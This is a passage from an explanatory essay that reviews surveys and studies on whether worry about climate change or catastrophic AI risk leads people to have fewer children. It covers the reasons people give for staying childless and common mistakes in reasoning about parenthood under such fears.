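The opinions measure included whether people expected a major environmental disaster soon. If fear for the child were keeping people childless, this measure should have predicted births, but it didn't. Powdthavee and his colleagues suggest that actions may reveal commitment better than words do. They acknowledge that they can't establish the cause, or separate people who chose not to have children from those who couldn't. People who cycle to work and rarely fly may also differ from others in ways that the study's controls for income, education, marriage and health didn't capture.

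*Too Worried about the Environment to Have Children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2023) followed people born between 1965 and 2000, using a German survey that had asked about environmental worries every year since 1984. Worry did not predict whether people had a first child. Very worried people did become parents later, but only among those born before 1970.

The British and German studies both found that how worried people say they are is a poor guide to whether they have children, although one found a link with births and the other mostly didn't. *Climate and the Crib*, from the Christian think tank Cardus, reports the same for Canadian women. Worry about the climate had no significant effect on how many children they had, and its link with their ideal family size mostly reflected their politics. *Climate change narratives and first births in the UK* (Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues,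 2026) found that people exposed to a lot of climate news were less likely to have a first child, but only if they also held strong pro-environmental attitudes. How much long-term danger people expected from climate change made no significant difference.

So some committed environmentalists probably have fewer children, but most worried people don't. The main gap in this evidence is the youngest people, because it's too early to know how many children they will have. Those born in 2000 were 20 when the German data ended, and many of Hickman's respondents are still in their twenties.

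### The reasons people give

In 2025 the United Nations Population Fund published a survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. About one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted. Over half said that money, housing, childcare or insecure work had limited or would limit the size of their families, and about a fifth mentioned fears about climate change, war, pandemics and similar problems. Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults suggests people aren't simply choosing smaller families* (2026) concludes that circumstances hold people back more than any rejection of parenthood does. Resilience's *Are people really having fewer kids than they want?* (2026) disputes such claims and blames "pronatalist misinformation" for them. The survey supports only a modest version of the claim, because most respondents did not expect to have fewer children than they wanted.

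People who expect to have no children give different answers. The Pew Research Center surveyed 770 Americans under 50 who had no children and thought they were unlikely to have any. The most common major reason, given by 57%, was that they just didn't want to. A Harris Poll for the finance company Credit Karma in April 2026, published by Philomath News, surveyed 629 Americans aged 18 to 45 who didn't want any children, didn't want any more, or were unsure.

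| Reason | Pew Research Center, 2024 | Harris Poll, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting children | 57% | 10% |
| Money | 36% | 33% (cost of living) |
| The state of the world | 38% | 22% |
| The environment | 26% | 10% |

The large difference in the first row is partly because the Harris Poll also included parents and undecided people. How the pollsters asked probably matters too. Pew asked people to rate each reason as major, minor or not a reason at all, while much of the Harris Poll concerned family finances. A figure for how many people stay childless "because of" something is hard to interpret without knowing the question they were asked.

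Pew's respondents could name several major reasons, so the 26% who named the environment may have had stronger reasons too. Cohen (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Most Americans who aren’t having children don’t want to* to check this. Because 93% of those who named the environment also named the state of the world, he combined the two. Of all respondents, 40% gave at least one of them as a major reason, but only 1.3%, about ten people, gave no other reason. He also combined not wanting children, not liking them, and wanting to focus on other things. At least one of these was a major reason for 67% of respondents, and 14.5% gave no other kind of reason.

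Of those who named the environment or the state of the world, 82% also named at least one reason in the "don't want" group. Cohen takes this as strong evidence that the environment has little influence of its own. That slightly overstates the case, because someone who decided against children over climate change ten years ago might truthfully answer now that she doesn't want any, and the survey can't show which came first. The other 18%, about 7% of the whole sample, gave no "don't want" reason, though most gave some further reason, such as money or the lack of a partner. A threat could plausibly have been decisive for some of them.

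Similarly, over a third of Pew's respondents said they couldn't afford a child, but fewer than 1% gave that as their only reason. The Independent reported that in the American Family Survey of 3,000 people in August 2025, respondents named finances twice as often as any other reason for limiting family size. Yet births have fallen in countries where incomes have risen. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) attributes the decline mainly to "shifting priorities", as careers, leisure and new expectations of parents have made parenthood less central to adult life. Cohen warns that reasons for having no children may differ from reasons for stopping at one, so his results don't explain the fall in birth rates either.

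No poll published before December 2026 seems to have offered respondents AI as a reason for not having children. Pollsters have measured fear of AI instead. Americans are more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, according to a Chapman University survey described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points out that people who believe this go to work and use chatbots as before.

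Such an answer is hard to interpret. In 2011 followers of the American preacher Harold Camping expected the world to end on 21 May. Economists offered some of them either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, after that date. Nearly all took the $5, so they clearly meant what they said. Probably few of YouGov's 53% have made a comparable choice, so the poll doesn't establish that half of Americans now have a serious objection to having children. Birth records can't provide evidence yet, because a baby conceived in the week of Coxon's resignation would be due in June 2027.

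### Choices made by people close to AI

So far, the only accounts of how AI affects the decision come from individuals. In the 2022 online discussion, people's estimates of the risk didn't determine their choices. The man who decided against a second child and the man from the pessimistic research institute, who was having one, both took the danger very seriously. The second offered his decision as an example of acting on his stated views. A third contributor, who also expected advanced AI soon, had two young children, did not regret having them and thought he would probably have another.

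Nikola Jurkovic describes a different kind of loss in *Mourning a life without AI*. He had hoped to raise a family in a world similar to ours and now thinks he probably won't get to, even though he expects AI to make his own life much better on average.

A mother expecting her second child wrote in reply to *Would you have a baby in 2024* that, before her first, she had assumed having a child would not be worthwhile if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. Her change of mind is a good example of the experience L. A. Paul thinks nobody can foresee, but it is evidence only of what that month was worth to her, not to the baby.

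When Rodriguez and Wiblin, two hosts of the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed parenthood in September 2025, Wiblin was already a father and Rodriguez was six months pregnant. Wiblin expects AI to replace human workers in the coming decades, so he doesn't worry about a shrinking population. Most of their conversation covered more familiar matters, such as Rodriguez's terrible nausea and whether a good parent has to spend every weekend playing with a toddler.

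In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise describes how the prospect of advanced AI affects the way she raises her children. Her family travels more, even when this means missing school, and she tries to live as if life might be short. But her children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She tells them little about AI. They worry more about climate change and the loss of panda habitats, which they have heard about from other people.

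These accounts show that thoughtful people can believe in a large risk and have children without being miserable, but not how common this is, because parents who regret having a child rarely say so under their own names, and people who quietly decided against having one seldom write about it.

### Mistakes and how to recognise them

How accurately people estimate the danger does not determine whether they decide well. There is evidence for some of the mistakes they are likely to make, but others are conjecture, at least for AI.

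One mistake is to treat a group's shared mood as evidence about the world. A parent in the 2022 discussion warned that the sense of "everyone freaking out" in an online community is mostly a feedback loop, in which people pick up one another's feelings. That is conjecture, but other research shows that a group's mood can change independently of the danger. In Germany, the share of people with major worries about the environment fell from 62% in 1989 to 23% by the end of the 1990s, Peters and colleagues note, while carbon dioxide kept accumulating. Some of the fall may have been reasonable, because part of the earlier worry was about acid rain. A survey of nearly 10,000 people, reported in Fox News' *Why people really stopped having kids* (2026), found that friends, family and culture shape decisions about having children.

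Someone shows signs of this mistake when her estimate of the risk rose after she changed friends or spent a week online, and she can't name an argument or a fact that raised it. People pick up calm from those around them just as easily. A woman whose friends are all having babies and never mention AI has learned nothing about the danger from their silence. But a group may be frightened because its members know something, as AI researchers might, so the remedy is to ask what they know.

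Another mistake is to cite a global threat for a choice made on other grounds. Cohen's overlaps and the Canadian results on politics make it likely that this is common for climate change, though neither can prove any one person's motives. Whether people do the same with AI is conjecture. A simple test is to imagine that the danger disappeared tomorrow. If a man would feel relieved and start planning for a baby, the danger was a real reason. If he would first look for another excuse, he probably doesn't want children, which is a good reason in itself. Blaming AI instead can hurt his partner, who may spend years hoping for better news when no news would change his mind. People who want a baby can make the same mistake, for instance by giving the shrinking population as their reason.

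Some people count only the bad outcomes. The 56% of young people who thought humanity was doomed by climate change were far more pessimistic than most climate scientists, so there is good evidence of excessive pessimism about that threat. It is unknown whether people worried about AI make the same mistake, and a high estimate of the risk is not in itself a mistake. The sign of one would be that someone can describe several ways for the world to end but has never pictured an ordinary afternoon with a six-year-old. The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will cure every disease by the time the child is grown, and not consider what happens if it doesn't.

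People may also concentrate on the dramatic danger and ignore ordinary ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. Nobody seems to have tested whether prospective parents do something similar. Under the 2026 expert panel's forecast for rapid progress, a child's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe before turning eighteen could be around 1%, and an American child's risk of dying by that age from all the usual causes is a little under 1%. But a parent who accepts Hubinger's much higher estimate isn't wrong to think about AI first.

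Most ordinary risks don't kill anyone, but some, such as parents separating, losing their jobs or becoming depressed, can matter more to a child's daily life than anything AI companies do. Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults and asked them to judge invented lives with randomly varied features. Childless people aged 25 to 34 who had never married thought that a good relationship, a career, money and a home would each add much more to their satisfaction than children. They expected that having children without a good relationship would make their lives worse. A couple who argue every night about p(doom) might do better to consider the state of their relationship first.

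In the same experiment, people who had married and had children judged that children make life better. They may have always felt that way, or parenthood may have changed them, and the survey doesn't show which. Either way, a childless person's guess about how much she would enjoy having children could be too high or too low. This uncertainty is relevant to the last mistake, which is to consider the regret that could follow one choice but not the other.

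There is good evidence that people regret both having children and not having them. In a 2021 YouGov survey of British parents, 8% regretted having children, and another 6% had regretted it in the past. About 6% of the parents in Schneider-Mayerson and Leong's sample felt some remorse because of climate change. In the United Nations survey, 31% of people over 50 had fewer children than they had wanted. Much depends on whether people without children wanted them. The psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal found no evidence that older people in Michigan who had chosen to be childless had more regrets about their lives than older parents did.

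We can only conjecture that people who fear AI forget one side of this, but the discussions of it are lopsided. The person who began the 2022 discussion asked whether it would be his fault if his children died. Someone replied by asking him to imagine how he would feel if he stayed childless out of fear and no catastrophe came. Some people hope to avoid the choice by waiting, because they think a friendly superintelligence would let them have children at any age. Waiting helps only if AI turns out extremely well, since they will just be older if nothing much happens.

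Surveys of regret about having or not having children mostly cover people who were not responding to a threat of catastrophe when they decided. People who stayed childless in the early 1980s because they expected a nuclear war are now mostly in their sixties and seventies, and nobody seems to have asked them whether they regret the decision.
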